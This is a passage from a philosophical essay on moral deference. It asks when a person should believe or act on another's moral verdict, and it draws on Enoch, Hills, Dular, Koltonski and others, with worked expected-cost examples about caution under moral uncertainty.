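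The people at risk may also prefer that you decide for yourself. Your daughter might want you to use your own judgment about when to tell her bad news, even though your neighbour is wiser about these things. If she knows and accepts that you are more likely to get it wrong, she has little reason to complain that you didn't ask the neighbour. Enoch has no such permission from the people the war would kill.

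### When are other things equal?

The duty Enoch proposes, to keep the risk to others low, applies only when other things are equal. Pessimists think they never quite are, because there is always some reason not to defer. If they are right, Enoch's argument doesn't show that anyone must defer until we know how strong that reason is. Howell can therefore agree with Enoch about nearly every case and remain a pessimist, because he says that not deferring keeps its value even when the risk outweighs it.

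It also follows that Enoch can't use the risk argument to show that there are no reasons against deferring. He can say that the known reasons against a single act of deference, such as the explanation the manager owed her employee, look weak beside a large risk to someone else. Reasons like these will rarely be strong enough to justify not deferring when following the judge would prevent twenty wrongs in a hundred, but they might be when it would prevent only four minor ones.

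Knutzen also objects that Enoch's argument "massively overgeneralizes". Enoch finds no significant moral reasons against deferring, so it seems people would have to defer whenever they reasonably thought someone else was more likely to be right. For many of us, that would be most of the time.

In one of Sreenivasan's examples, his poor cousin from the country is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to stay. Sreenivasan could put him on the floor of his tiny flat, pay for a modest hotel, or ask a friend with more room to take him in. He doesn't know whether it would be ungenerous not to pay for the hotel, so he asks his friend Gina, who is a model of generosity. She says the other friend's couch is perfectly good. Sreenivasan uses a case like this to argue that nothing is wrong with deferring. But it would be strange to call him reckless if he had thought about it for a minute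 and offered his cousin the couch without asking her.

Knutzen concludes that the risk can settle whether to defer only if it is serious enough. He thinks people clearly must defer when they have to act, the stakes are substantial, and they reasonably believe that someone else is better placed to judge. His examples are whether to let a person in a coma die and whether to torture a terrorism suspect. He presumes such cases are exceptional for most people, but they may be more common than that. Parents, managers, doctors and jurors quite often make decisions that could seriously wrong someone, even if nobody's life is at stake.

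He also points out that nobody has to live the morally safest possible life. That is true, but it doesn't answer Enoch, who only asks people to avoid a risk when other things are equal. Whether they should defer therefore depends on how much they would lose by deferring. A driver doesn't have to stay at home to avoid hitting anyone, but if two roads to work are equally quick and one goes past a school, she should take the other.

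Asking a better judge often has drawbacks. Sreenivasan would have to ring Gina and wait for an answer, and if he did this about every small favour she might stop picking up the phone. Deferring all the time could also increase the risk of wrongdoing in the long run, if it leaves people as short of practice in deciding as Covaci fears. Suppose Ruth faces a hundred moral decisions in a year and can reach Nora for 40 of them. If she asks all 40 times, she gets out of practice and is right only 60% of the time on her own. She would make about 28 mistakes, four with Nora's help and 24 without it. If she asks only 20 times and stays in practice, so that she is right 70% of the time on her own, she would make about 26 mistakes, two with Nora's help and 24 without it. These numbers are invented too, but they show that even someone who cared only about avoiding wrongdoing might have good reason to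 decide many things for herself.

But this reply depends on the facts. If Ruth would lose no skill, and Nora were always available and never minded being asked, the risk argument would favour asking Nora about nearly everything. Enoch could accept that, and say that it seems absurd only because nobody has a friend like that. Knutzen would say that Ruth should still decide some small matters for herself. He seems right about the cousin's bed, where a mistake would be slightly ungenerous and the cousin might never notice. He is less clearly right about anything that the person affected would mind a great deal.

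### Does the argument reach belief?

Enoch thinks he should *believe* that the war is wrong as well as vote against it. But the duty he appeals to is a duty not to do wrong, and elsewhere he denies that beliefs in themselves are ever a form of wrongdoing. In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre discuss a party guest who assumes, because of another guest's race, that he is one of the caterer's staff, and asks him for a drink. Both the belief and the request seem to wrong him, but Enoch and Spectre argue that the belief does not.

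If they are right, the duty to keep the risk of wrongdoing low can apply to beliefs only because of what people do as a result. Even if they are wrong, the duty wouldn't apply directly to most moral beliefs. The guest might understandably resent what the other guest believes about him, but it is harder to see how Enoch would wrong anyone merely by thinking a war was justified, if he never said so or acted on it.

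Beliefs guide action, and someone who believes Alon will probably find it easier to vote as Alon says. That gives Enoch a practical reason to want to believe him, but he needs evidence to do so, which Alon's record may also provide. If that record makes it 79% likely that the war is wrong, Enoch should at least become much less confident that it is justified. He would then be changing his mind because of the evidence, as he would about the weather, and not because of a duty to avoid wrongdoing. A pessimist could therefore accept the whole risk argument and still object to believing Alon.

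In practice, it may be hard to follow Alon's judgment without believing him. Enoch could vote against the war and still think it was justified. But if he should follow Alon's judgment when he votes, he should probably also follow it when he discusses the war with his students or decides whether to give money to a group that supports it. He would have to notice every time his own opinion was about to make a difference, and set it aside. Few people could keep that up for the length of a war, and it would be much easier for him if he came to believe that Alon was right.

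## Which cases pull belief and action apart?

Enoch would find it hard to keep voting and speaking as Alon advises about a war that Enoch privately thinks is justified. But it sometimes makes sense to follow an adviser's moral advice without believing it, and occasionally to believe it without following it. A lot depends on whether the adviser says an act is forbidden, permitted or required.

### Forbidding and permitting

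Hana is editing a documentary about a hospital. Her best shot shows a stranger crying in the car park, and she can't find him to ask for his consent. She is 95% sure that using the shot would be fine. If she is wrong, using it would be ten times as bad as cutting it for no reason, so we can score the badness of these mistakes as 10 and 1. She can then multiply each score by the chance that she would be making that mistake. The expected badness is 0.5 for using the shot (5% of 10) and 0.95 for cutting it (95% of 1), so she should use it.

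Then she asks Leo, a colleague who gets 80% of such questions right, whether the act is wrong or fine. He knows no relevant facts that she lacks, and he says that using the shot would be wrong. In a hundred cases like this one, using the shot would be wrong in five, and Leo would say so in four of them. It would be fine in the other 95, but he would still call it wrong in 19. So when he objects, he is right in four cases out of 23, or about 17%. Hana should still be about 83% sure that the shot is fine. But she should cut it, because using it is now worse in expectation than cutting it.

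Suppose she had started out 95% sure that using the shot was *wrong*, and Leo had told her it was fine. She should then be about 83% sure that it was wrong, and she should still cut the shot.

| Hana's situation | Chance that using the shot is wrong | Expected cost of using it | Expected cost of cutting it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinks it is fine | 5% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Leo then says it is wrong | 17% | 1.74 | 0.83 |
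| Thinks it is wrong | 95% | 9.50 | 0.05 |
| Leo then says it is fine | 83% | 8.26 | 0.17 |

Given these stakes, Hana should cut the shot whenever the chance that it is wrong is above one in eleven, or about 9%. If she starts at 5%, an objection from anyone who is right two-thirds of the time is enough that she should cut it. If she starts at 95%, she should use the shot only if someone who is right about 99.5% of the time tells her it is acceptable.

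This comparison exaggerates the difference, because 5% is much closer to 9% than 95% is. If Hana had started out thinking there was a 16% chance that the shot was wrong, she would have been cutting it out of caution. Leo's approval would then have brought the chance down to about 4.5%, and she could have used the shot, though she would have thought it was probably fine all along. So permission, too, can change what someone should do without changing what she believes. Action and belief can diverge because Hana needs only a 9% chance of wrongdoing to have reason to cut the shot, but much more than that to believe that using it is wrong.

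Eleanor's friend told her that eating meat is wrong. In an example from *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, Stephanie tells John that eating meat is permissible, and he believes her. His belief seems just as odd as Eleanor's. But acting on mistaken testimony would lead John to wrong the animals he eats, while Eleanor would only miss some good meals.

### How far does caution go?

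Some philosophers defend this kind of caution even when nobody has given any advice. In *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, Guerrero (2007) describes Douglas, who has thought hard about whether pigs have significant moral status and can't decide. He kills and eats a pig anyway, although he has other food he would enjoy. Guerrero thinks Douglas is to blame even if pigs turn out to lack that status, because he knew he didn't know whether they had it and believed that nothing of substantial moral significance compelled him to kill the pig. So Douglas may suspend judgment about pigs, but that doesn't permit him to kill one. Guerrero adds that we would want aliens who came to Earth and couldn't tell whether humans had moral status to follow the same principle.

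Guerrero's principle looks too strict when someone is nearly sure. A woman who was 95% sure that trees have no significant moral status would apparently be to blame for having one cut down for a desk. Guerrero considers limiting the principle to people who are less than about 80% sure. But with a cut-off like that, Hana could keep her shot despite Leo's objection, since she is still 83% sure that it is fine. No single cut-off will work for every choice, because it also matters how bad each mistake would be.

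In *Abortion and Moral Risk*, Moller (2011) takes the more flexible view that the chance of doing wrong gives people a reason not to act, but one that other reasons can outweigh. The strength of this reason depends on how likely the act is to be wrong, how wrong it would be and how much the person would have to give up to avoid it. It also matters whether the person is responsible for having to make the choice, and whether refraining would carry a moral risk of its own.

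Moller thinks that vegetarianism carries no such risk, since no moral view seems to forbid avoiding meat. *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* makes a similar argument about meat, abortion and charitable giving, based on how controversial these issues are. But MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, point out that when people buy beef, farmers raise cattle that would otherwise never have lived. If those cattle have fairly happy lives, some moral views imply that not buying beef is wrong. A restricted diet also takes time and money that could go towards saving people's lives. Few people will buy beef for these reasons, but they show that refraining isn't always as safe as it looks. If cutting the shot needlessly would be a loss of 3 instead of 1, perhaps because the shot would help viewers understand what patients' families go through, Hana should use it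 despite Leo's objection.

She should also consider how strict Leo is. Suppose he objects to 95% of the things that are wrong, but also to 60% of the things that are fine. His objection would then raise her estimate of the chance that the shot is wrong from 5% to less than 8%, and she could still use it. His approval would be worth more than before, because he rarely gives it. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the shot was wrong could drop to about 5% after hearing his approval, and go ahead.

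Hana also shouldn't keep asking colleagues until somebody objects. If Leo had his original record, independent approval from an equally reliable colleague would bring her back to 5%.

### Being told to do something terrible

Hana can avoid the risk by cutting the shot, but sometimes no option is safe. Suppose Irene's brother is in a coma, and a wise family friend tells her she must let him die. If she does and the friend is wrong, she will have ended a life she should have protected. If he is right and she ignores him, she may be prolonging her brother's suffering. Moller thinks the risks on each side are roughly equal in debates about euthanasia and capital punishment. It may be wrong to kill a dying infant, for example, but also wrong to let it go on suffering horribly.

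If the two mistakes would be equally bad, Irene should do whatever is more likely to be right, so her action should match her belief. She should follow her friend only if his verdict makes her more than 50% sure that she must let her brother die.

Most people would probably think it worse to wrongly let the brother die than to wrongly keep him alive. If it is twice as bad, Irene should let him die only if she is more than two-thirds sure that she must. Suppose she starts out 30% sure and her friend, like Leo, is right 80% of the time. His verdict should raise her confidence to about 63%. She should then think he is probably right, but she still shouldn't do what he says. Hana, by contrast, should do what Leo said although he was probably mistaken.

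Knutzen thinks life-and-death choices like this one are among the clearest cases for following a better judge. High stakes make it important to get the answer right, but they give Irene a reason to follow her friend only if he judges this kind of question better than she does. Very few people have a track record with decisions about coma patients. Irene may also be able to delay withdrawing life support, which she can't undo, and first ask her friend why he thinks she must do it, although her brother may be suffering in the meantime.

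Sometimes a person can take a middle course, even if nobody thinks it is the right one. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, a doctor with one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman, Anne, and a chimpanzee, Charlotte. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. If she gives Anne the whole vial, Anne will have 50 units of welfare and Charlotte will die. If she gives it all to Charlotte, Charlotte will have 100 units and Anne will die. If she splits it, each will have 49.

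Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on either view. It produces 49 units of value instead of 50 if only humans count, and 98 instead of 100 if chimpanzees count equally. But on average it is worth 73.5, while each of the other options is worth 50. MacAskill and colleagues think Susan should split the vial. If she were undecided because two equally good advisers disagreed, one telling her to save Anne and the other to save Charlotte, she should then split the vial even though both advisers would call that wrong.

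### One dinner or seven thousand

Knutzen, who gave the example of the arctic foxes, thinks it is generally worse to keep a moral belief purely on someone's word than to form it that way, which isn't true of ordinary factual beliefs. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a student can't follow his professor's argument for a moral conclusion but accepts the conclusion on the professor's authority. If the student later thinks about it and comes to see the point, little has gone wrong. It is much worse if he never does and still believes it years later only because the professor said so. Knutzen doesn't think it matters much where a moral belief comes from. He imagines waking up in the middle of the night believing that eating meat is wrong, and says nobody should care how he got the belief if he then finds good reasons for it.

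He allows some exceptions. Moral reflection is demanding, and some people may do more good by spending the time on something else. And if someone will predictably think less clearly when she is older, it may matter more that she thinks for herself now than later.

Ruth could report Martin only once, but a diet involves a new choice at every meal. Suppose Eleanor has guests tonight and must decide whether to serve lamb. She has no time to think the ethics through, so she follows her friend's advice and makes a vegetable curry. That seems fine. But if she is still avoiding meat twenty years later and has never thought about why, that is disappointing in the same way as the student's belief. If she follows advice about everything else too, she may also get out of practice at deciding for herself, which is what worries Covaci.

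However, what she should do about it differs between belief and action. Eleanor can suspend judgment about whether eating meat is wrong while she thinks it over, but she has to eat something in the meantime. If she isn't sure, caution gives her a reason to keep avoiding meat. Having deferred for twenty years is a good reason for her to start thinking about the question, but not to eat meat while she does.

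It would be different if Eleanor's friend had told her that eating meat was fine. Eating meat once on a friend's word might be excusable, say at a wedding where there was nothing else to eat. But in twenty years Eleanor would eat about seven thousand dinners. If her friend was mistaken, each dinner with meat may have added to the harm, and she had plenty of time to discover the mistake and to learn whether her friend was generally a good judge. So a habit based on someone's permission can be harder to defend than one based on a prohibition, even if the person has thought equally little about both.

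### When only you would pay for the mistake

Knutzen suspects something is also wrong with deferring about many personal questions, such as whom to marry, whether to have chemotherapy or what to do with a free afternoon. He thinks you should normally settle these questions yourself, even if someone else would be more likely to get them right.

Suppose Tomas has cancer and can't decide whether a few more months of life would be worth the nausea from chemotherapy. His sister, who has excellent judgment about such things and has known him all his life, says he ought to have it. Even if he believes her, he wrongs nobody by refusing, unless perhaps he has young children. Now suppose his small daughter has cancer instead, and his sister gives the same advice about her. He could have just as much reason to believe his sister as before, but he is much less free to ignore her, because he can't accept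 a risk for a child as easily as for himself. Enoch's argument in *Moral Deference*, that people must keep their risk of doing wrong low, therefore has much more force when the patient is the daughter.

Tomas's case separates believing his sister from following her advice only if she knows better than he does what would be good for him. If he is the best judge of what a few more months are worth to him, as people often are in personal choices, he has less reason to believe her as well as less reason to follow her. If she does know better and he doesn't follow her advice, some people will say he is being foolish, but few will say he is doing wrong.

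In a case that Moller uses to make a different point, your husband wants to bet the farm on a company's shares because of complicated calculations about currencies and consumer demand. You remind him how easy it is to get such calculations wrong. According to Moller, this may not be a reason for him to change his mind about the shares, but it is a very good reason to admit that he could be mistaken. If he lived alone, he could reply that the farm was his to risk. But you would lose your home too if the shares fell, so he shouldn't make the bet even if he still thinks they will rise.

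### Testimony about oppression

Pearlman and Williams defend a duty to defer to marginalised people in both belief and action, though other considerations can override it. They think a listener has good reason to believe such a speaker if she knows more about the matter, the listener has no good reason to think her claim false, and the listener should trust her. They also think refusing to believe her can be disrespectful, because the listener may fail to recognise her expertise or to treat her as someone who can make moral claims on others. This disrespect is worse because people have so often ignored members of her group.

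Although this deference is impure, the cases still show how testimony can bear differently on belief and action. In one version of their café example, the owner has never come across the idea of being nonbinary and doesn't really follow what her customer is saying about the mermaid sign. Pearlman and Williams think that she ought to believe the customer but may not realise it, whereas the conversation should be enough for her to realise that she ought to take the sign down. This seems right for much the same reason that Hana should cut her shot, since the café loses only a joke if the customer is mistaken.

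Pearlman and Williams's hardest case is a friend who tells you that a teacher molested her at school. She has lied to you before about a related matter. They think it would be irresponsible simply to believe her, but that you should still comfort her and warn her if a film you have picked contains sexual violence. They call this partial deference in action. Although her testimony is about what happened rather than what is right or wrong, the case shows that the same testimony can justify one action and not another. Comforting her does little harm even if she is lying, but you would need better evidence before publicly accusing the teacher.

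If someone is uncertain about a moral question and thinks another person is more reliable, that would normally be a reason to defer. Dular (2017), in *Moral Testimony under Oppression*, argues that in these conditions people have a moral obligation not to defer. She argues that self-doubt and judgments about who is reliable vary with social status and are products of oppressive hierarchies, and that deferring helps to keep those hierarchies going.

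Suppose a junior nurse named Amara thinks a consultant is wrong to hide a diagnosis from an elderly patient. The consultant is confident and she isn't, and she assumes he judges better. But she may assume this only because people have interrupted her all her life and listened to men like him. If so, she doesn't have good reason to think he is a better judge, which counts equally against believing him and against doing what he says. Dular's point about hierarchies would still count for something even if the consultant did judge better. It seems to apply more directly to what Amara does than to what she thinks, since her colleagues can see whether she goes along with him.

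This duty seems to have exceptions. If the consultant really is a better judge and a mistake by Amara would badly harm the patient, she shouldn't ignore him just to weaken a hierarchy, especially since one refusal will hardly weaken it. The café owner also seems to meet Dular's conditions, since she is uncertain and should think the customer knows better. But Dular's reason doesn't apply to her, because unjust hierarchies rarely lead café owners to trust nonbinary customers too much.

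In practice, Dular will often agree with Pearlman and Williams. For example, they would agree that a man should listen when the women in his office tell him that his remarks are sexist, and that the women shouldn't take his word that the remarks are harmless. Pearlman and Williams also accept that people can absorb views that oppress them, as when a gay man says that his own desires are morally reprehensible. They recommend suspending belief and investigating further if a speaker contradicts a consensus in his group. It is easier to suspend belief about the gay man's opinion than about a sign that is already on the wall.

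### Is it only a matter of stakes and time?

In most of these cases, the difference between belief and action shrinks or disappears if we change the stakes or the time available. If using the shot wrongly would be no worse than cutting it needlessly, Hana should act on her belief and use it, even after Leo's objection. If Eleanor had a month to decide whether to serve lamb, she could think the question through and wouldn't need to defer. More generally, the fact that a mistake would be terrible gives Hana a good reason to cut the shot, but it isn't evidence that using it would be a mistake.

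In her dissertation, *Knowing Better, Reasoning Together* (2017), Dular argues that the stakes matter to belief as well. She thinks people typically need to be in a better position to have moral knowledge than to have other knowledge, because more depends on their moral beliefs. These beliefs typically motivate people, and people blame and resent each other over morality. The stakes include other people's interests as well as the believer's. This would help to explain why it seems odd for Eleanor to rely on her friend about meat, but not odd to do so about the weather.

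If Dular is right, high stakes can widen the gap between the evidence needed to act on moral advice and the evidence needed to know that it is correct. Suppose that using the shot wrongly would be ten times as bad (100 instead of 10). Hana should then cut it if there is even a 1% chance that using it is wrong, so she should have cut it before she asked Leo. But she would need better evidence than before to *know* that using it was wrong. When someone forbids an act, higher stakes make it easier to justify following the advice but harder to know that the advice is correct. When someone permits an act that could seriously wrong another person, higher stakes make it harder both to justify following the advice and to know that it is correct.

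Acting on a moral verdict is often easier to justify than believing it when the adviser tells you not to do something and you would lose little by obeying. It can be harder to justify when he tells you to do something drastic, as Irene's friend did.

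## Can one reasonably act on a moral verdict one does not believe?

Hana thought that using her shot was probably fine, and she was still right to cut it. But there often seems to be something irrational about thinking one thing and doing another. A pessimist could use this to extend the case against believing moral testimony to acting on it:

1. People should not believe a moral claim on someone else's word.
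2. It is irrational for them to act on a moral claim they don't believe.
3. So they should not act on a moral claim on someone else's word.

Covaci doesn't need this argument, because her pessimism already covers action. It would be more useful to a pessimist whose reasons apply only to belief, because if it succeeds, any good reason not to believe a verdict is also a reason not to act on it.

### Acting against one's own judgment

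The claim about irrationality is persuasive because it appeals to *akrasia*, a Greek word for acting against your own judgment about what is best to do. For example, a woman who starts work at six decides that she should go to bed, then watches another episode. Campos (2020) explains that akrasia in the strict sense requires her to acknowledge, at least implicitly, that she is acting against her better judgment.

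Eleanor doesn't meet this condition if she gives up meat on her friend's word while still undecided. She believes neither that eating meat is wrong nor that avoiding it is a mistake, so she isn't acting against her own judgment.

Enoch's case is harder because he votes against a war he thinks is justified. But his opinion is about the war, not about how he should vote, and he would be akratic only if he had also concluded that he should vote to fund it even after taking Alon's record into account.

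Besides, people can be akratic, acting against their own judgment, and still do what they should. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. Huck may be irrational, but he shouldn't have turned Jim in. Likewise, even if it would have been irrational for Hannibal to save for his daughter's education on his sister's word, it doesn't follow that he should have spent the money on something else.

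### Is it enough to be fairly sure?

People often act on confidence that falls short of belief. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a thousand is 99.9% sure that it will lose. Many philosophers deny that she should believe outright that it will lose, but she would be foolish to quit her job before the draw. Similarly, if Ruth can become fairly sure that she must report Martin, she may not need to believe it to act reasonably in reporting him.

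A strict pessimist might object that another person's word shouldn't affect Ruth's confidence either. Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, examine a more moderate view, on which testimony is never a good basis for forming a moral judgment but is sometimes a good reason to revise one. Testimony gives such a reason when it serves as *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well you have handled your other evidence. Suppose you quickly work out that your share of a restaurant bill is £17.88. The nine other diners, who are as good at arithmetic as you, all get £17.99. You should suspect you made a mistake.

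Lee and colleagues find that the usual arguments for pessimism don't rule out using moral testimony to become less confident in a moral view. Someone who becomes less sure that eating meat is fine hasn't formed a new moral judgment, so the objection that she formed one without the proper feelings or understanding doesn't apply. An objection based on autonomy looks more promising. Roger Crisp argues that people who accept moral testimony hand over control of their moral sensibility, and it would be odd if this were a worry only when they formed new judgments. But noticing that your own thinking may have gone wrong seems to be part of thinking for yourself. If a reliable source told you that an undetectable drug had impaired your reasoning the last time you thought about a moral question, you should become less confident in your conclusion.

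The moderate view doesn't always give people enough to act on. Suppose Ruth had decided that Martin's promise to stop was sufficient, and Nora disagreed. If Ruth may treat Nora's verdict only as a sign that her own reasoning went wrong, she should set that reasoning aside, which might leave her about 50% sure that she must report him. She should then report him if failing the trainees would be worse than reporting him needlessly. But if the two mistakes would be equally bad, she has no reason to choose either option, even though Nora is right in about 79% of their disagreements. To become 79% sure, she has to treat Nora's verdict as evidence about what she owes the trainees. If Ruth had never formed an opinion, she would have no reasoning to set aside, and the moderate view wouldn't help her at all.

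In *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, Fritz makes a suggestion that would help her more. He distinguishes three responses to moral disagreement: becoming less confident, suspending judgment, and switching to the other person's belief. Only switching is deference in the pessimists' sense, and he argues that the most plausible kinds of pessimism don't rule out the other two.

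Hills disagrees. In a book that Fritz discusses, she says people should not revise a moral belief merely because others reject it, since their rejection can't explain why it is false. Fritz replies with two characters, Ephraim and Wanda, who both think carefully about the reasons for their moral views. Wanda also becomes slightly less confident whenever she learns that most people who have thought longer about a question disagree with her. She can still explain her views, apply them to new cases and act on the reasons behind them, so her humility does not reduce her understanding. Fritz adds that people who want moral understanding should also want to avoid thinking they understand something false, and that suspending judgment can help with this.

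He replies similarly to Howell's worry that deferential beliefs arrive without the right feelings and intuitions. A person who believes something on testimony can often look for arguments that would support it. But it would be odd for her to look for arguments that would make her exactly 20% less confident, instead of lowering her confidence because of the disagreement itself.

At the end of his paper, Fritz sketches a view on which people's confidence should follow the adviser's credentials, such as her track record, while outright moral belief must meet a much stricter standard. Ruth could then become 79% sure that she must report Martin, yet not believe it outright. That is enough to act on if wrongly reporting him would be as bad as wrongly failing to report him.

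This position suits pessimists, but it leaves them little to forbid. If Nora were right in 99% of their disagreements, it would be strange for Ruth to say that she was 99% sure she had to report Martin but didn't believe it. Fritz accepts that someone who was completely certain of a verdict would usually believe it, but he thinks such cases are as extreme as a child's deference to a parent, which most pessimists allow anyway.

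Lee and colleagues tentatively suggest another restriction. Suppose Sally and Bertie judge moral questions equally well, and both sincerely say that eating meat is wrong. Sally never eats it, while Bertie eats only steak and invests his spare money in factory farming. Lee and colleagues suspect that Bertie's word should count for less than Sally's, or for nothing. They reason that moral inquiry may aim at getting everyone to *act* rightly, and that if we eat less meat because of Bertie, he will go on eating his, so we will be no closer to that goal. But if Bertie is right about meat, some of us would be acting better than before, which seems like progress. Ignoring him would also be as bad for the animals as ignoring Sally.

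### Taking a verdict as a working premise

Being 79% sure may not be enough for Ruth to follow through on reporting Martin. She has to write the report, attend meetings and face Martin when he pleads with her, and she will do all of this badly if she reopens the question each time.

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that people's practical reasoning is guided by what they *accept* in a particular context as well as by what they believe. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context that you wouldn't accept in another. For example, Tom and Sara might order the food for their wedding on the premise that every guest will come, although they believe a few won't. They aren't pretending, since they will pay for the meals. L. Jonathan Cohen draws a similar distinction. On his account, roughly, to believe something is to be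 disposed to feel that it is true, and to accept it is to have a policy of using it as a premise. People can decide to adopt such a policy, but they can rarely decide what feels true to them.

In this sense, Ruth could accept that she must report Martin. At work, she would treat the question as settled, but if her sister asked her over dinner what she really thought, she could say she still wasn't sure.

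Acceptance fits Howell's version of action deference well because, as Pearlman and Williams point out, his version covers only acting as though the verdict is true. People who are only fairly sure of the verdict may prefer to hedge by following it in part.

However, acceptance doesn't explain why Ruth should rely on Nora. Tom and Sara have a reason to assume that everyone will come, because running out of food would be worse than having leftovers. Ruth needs some other reason to accept Nora's verdict instead of her own, such as her confidence that Nora is right. Some verdicts are also hard to confine to one context. If Eleanor takes it for granted at every meal for twenty years that eating meat is wrong, and teaches her children the same, it is difficult to say how she differs from someone who believes it.

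### "I ought to do what she says"

Ruth might have no settled view about Martin and still conclude that she ought to do what Nora says, because Nora judges such cases better and a mistake would harm the trainees. If she then reports Martin, she is doing what she thinks she ought to do, so she is not akratic.

But "I ought to do what Nora says" is a moral belief. Pessimists have little reason to object to it in itself, because Ruth reached it by her own reasoning and can explain it. They may worry more about its implication. If Ruth ought to do what Nora says, and Nora says to report Martin, then Ruth ought to report Martin. She now seems to have the belief the pessimists told her not to take from Nora.

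I think the pessimist would be wrong to worry, though the word "ought" makes this hard to see.

A belief about what Ruth should do can concern what she should do given everything she has to go on, including Nora's verdict, or what Martin's conduct and the missing pay themselves require. Her reasoning supports only the first kind of belief. Similarly, you can be sure that you ought to take an umbrella without believing that it will rain.

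Enoch can use the same distinction. He can think that the war looks justified to him while also thinking that he ought to vote against it. But if he thinks he ought to follow Alon, he can't consistently think that he ought, everything considered, to vote for the war, so he has to treat his own verdict as an initial opinion that Alon's can override.

A promise can bind someone to act on another person's judgment, regardless of who judges better. *A Good Friend Will Help You Move a Body* (Koltonski 2016) gives an example in which Subrena promises to help an acquaintance, Neelam, rehearse for an audition if Neelam needs it. Neelam decides that she does. Subrena thinks Neelam already knows her part perfectly, but Subrena ought to help anyway, because her promise left that decision to Neelam.

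Koltonski argues that close friendship can create the same kind of duty without a promise, even when the friends disagree about morality. In one example, Carl is a cook whose kitchen helper, Mustapha, wrongly blames him for a beating, attacks him, and dies by impaling himself on the large fork Carl is holding. The local police are corrupt and will probably get Carl convicted of murder, and his health is so poor that he might not survive prison. His friend Dave works at a cemetery, where they could hide the body, but then Mustapha's wife and son would never learn what happened to him. Carl can't call the police or hide the body without Dave's help.

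Suppose Carl thinks they must call the police, while Dave thinks they may hide the body. Koltonski says Dave should help Carl make the call. If Dave insisted on hiding the body for Carl's own good, he would be treating Carl like a child. Now suppose instead that Carl wants to hide the body and Dave thinks it is wrong. Koltonski says Dave should still do what Carl thinks is right, even if Carl is mistaken.

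Dave has this duty only if the matter chiefly concerns Carl's aims rather than his own and the disagreement doesn't result from a flaw in Carl's thinking. If Dave risked prison too, he could act on his own view. Dave must also have good reason to trust that Carl is committed to acting morally. He can remain as convinced as ever that Carl is wrong, but he isn't akratic, because he has concluded that the decision is Carl's to make.

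Koltonski is persuasive about calling the police, since Carl would suffer most of the consequences. Hiding the body is different, because Mustapha's family would suffer if it were a mistake. Koltonski considers the objection that Dave should help only with the option that would be less bad if wrong. He replies that Carl, if he has thought responsibly, will already have taken those risks into account. But Dave can reasonably think that Carl has given them too little weight, and Mustapha's wife never agreed to let Carl decide. Acting on a verdict he rejects may be reasonable for Dave without being right.

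The limited deference that Jones and Schroeter defend is part of deliberating well together, whereas Dave defers only after he and Carl have finished deliberating and still disagree.

### Two kinds of moral belief

The argument from akrasia has so far treated belief as a single state. In *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, Hills (2015) thinks moral judgments can be beliefs of two kinds. A *narrow belief* aims at knowledge, so it should respond to all good evidence, including testimony. What she calls a *ulief* aims at understanding. You have one if you judge that a rise in sales tax is unjust because you see that it would fall hardest on the poor. An argument or a counterexample should affect your ulief, but even a reliable person's bare assertion that the tax is fair should not. A ulief is a full moral judgment that can be true or false, and people can reason from it and act on it.

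If Hills is right, the argument from akrasia uses "believe" in two ways. Her reasons for pessimism show that people shouldn't form *uliefs* on testimony. But narrow beliefs can guide action too, so acting on a verdict without a matching ulief needn't be irrational. She imagines that a seriously ill friend asks you to help them die, and you consult a priest you rightly admire. If you trust his answer, you will know what to do. Hills thinks you fall short of full virtue if you act on his answer, even if you do the right thing.

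Hills also thinks that the two kinds of belief can conflict, and suggests that they may have done so in Stanley Milgram's experiments. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man electric shocks that rose in steps of 15 volts. The shocks weren't real, but the volunteers could hear him scream and demand to be let out. Even so, 65% of them continued to 450 volts. On one interpretation, they took the experimenter to be an expert on how to behave in his laboratory, so they narrowly believed that it was acceptable to continue. Hills suggests that they also had a ulief that it was wrong, which would explain why so many of them hesitated and protested.

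This is a good warning against acting on a verdict that your own understanding firmly opposes. But the volunteers had little reason to think that the experimenter was a better moral judge than they were, and he was telling them to hurt someone. Hannibal's sister had often been right where he had been wrong, and she was telling him to be fairer to his daughter. If Hannibal believed that daughters don't need college, his daughter would have been better off if he had acted on a narrow belief instead.

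### Running the argument backwards

Someone who thinks that Ruth must report Martin, but that it is irrational to act without believing, can conclude that Ruth ought to believe Nora. Reisner and Van Weelden (2015) defend a similar conclusion in *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*. In their example, Gillian runs aground on an island whose inhabitants are at war with each other and with all visitors. She meets one of them and can be sure of escaping only if she shoots him with a harpoon gun, but he may mean her no harm. She will face more choices like this and won't have time to think them through.

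Gillian has brought some unusual devices but can take only one ashore. Two would each display a moral expert's relevant beliefs on her glasses. Another contains a pill that would speed up her reasoning, so that she quickly reached the conclusions she would otherwise need plenty of time to reach. The experts are still more likely to be right than she is, even with the pill. Reisner and Van Weelden assume that Gillian is *enkratic*, meaning that she does what she believes she ought to do. If she believes an expert, she will therefore wrong fewer people. That gives her a moral reason to believe the expert, in addition to the ordinary reason that the expert's word is good evidence.

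They call moral reasons of this kind *convergent* because such reasons favour believing what is likely to be true. A pessimist who tells Gillian to take the pill for the sake of her understanding or virtue has to appeal to *non-convergent* reasons, which favour a way of forming beliefs that will give her fewer true ones. Reisner and Van Weelden accept that there may be such reasons, but doubt that they outweigh both the evidence and the harm Gillian would do to other people.

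Many philosophers think that only evidence can be a reason to believe something. On their view, the harm Gillian might do is a reason for her to act by taking an expert's device, but not a reason to believe what it displays. Reisner and Van Weelden reject that view of belief. But even if it is correct, a pessimist has to explain why Gillian should leave the experts' devices on the ship.

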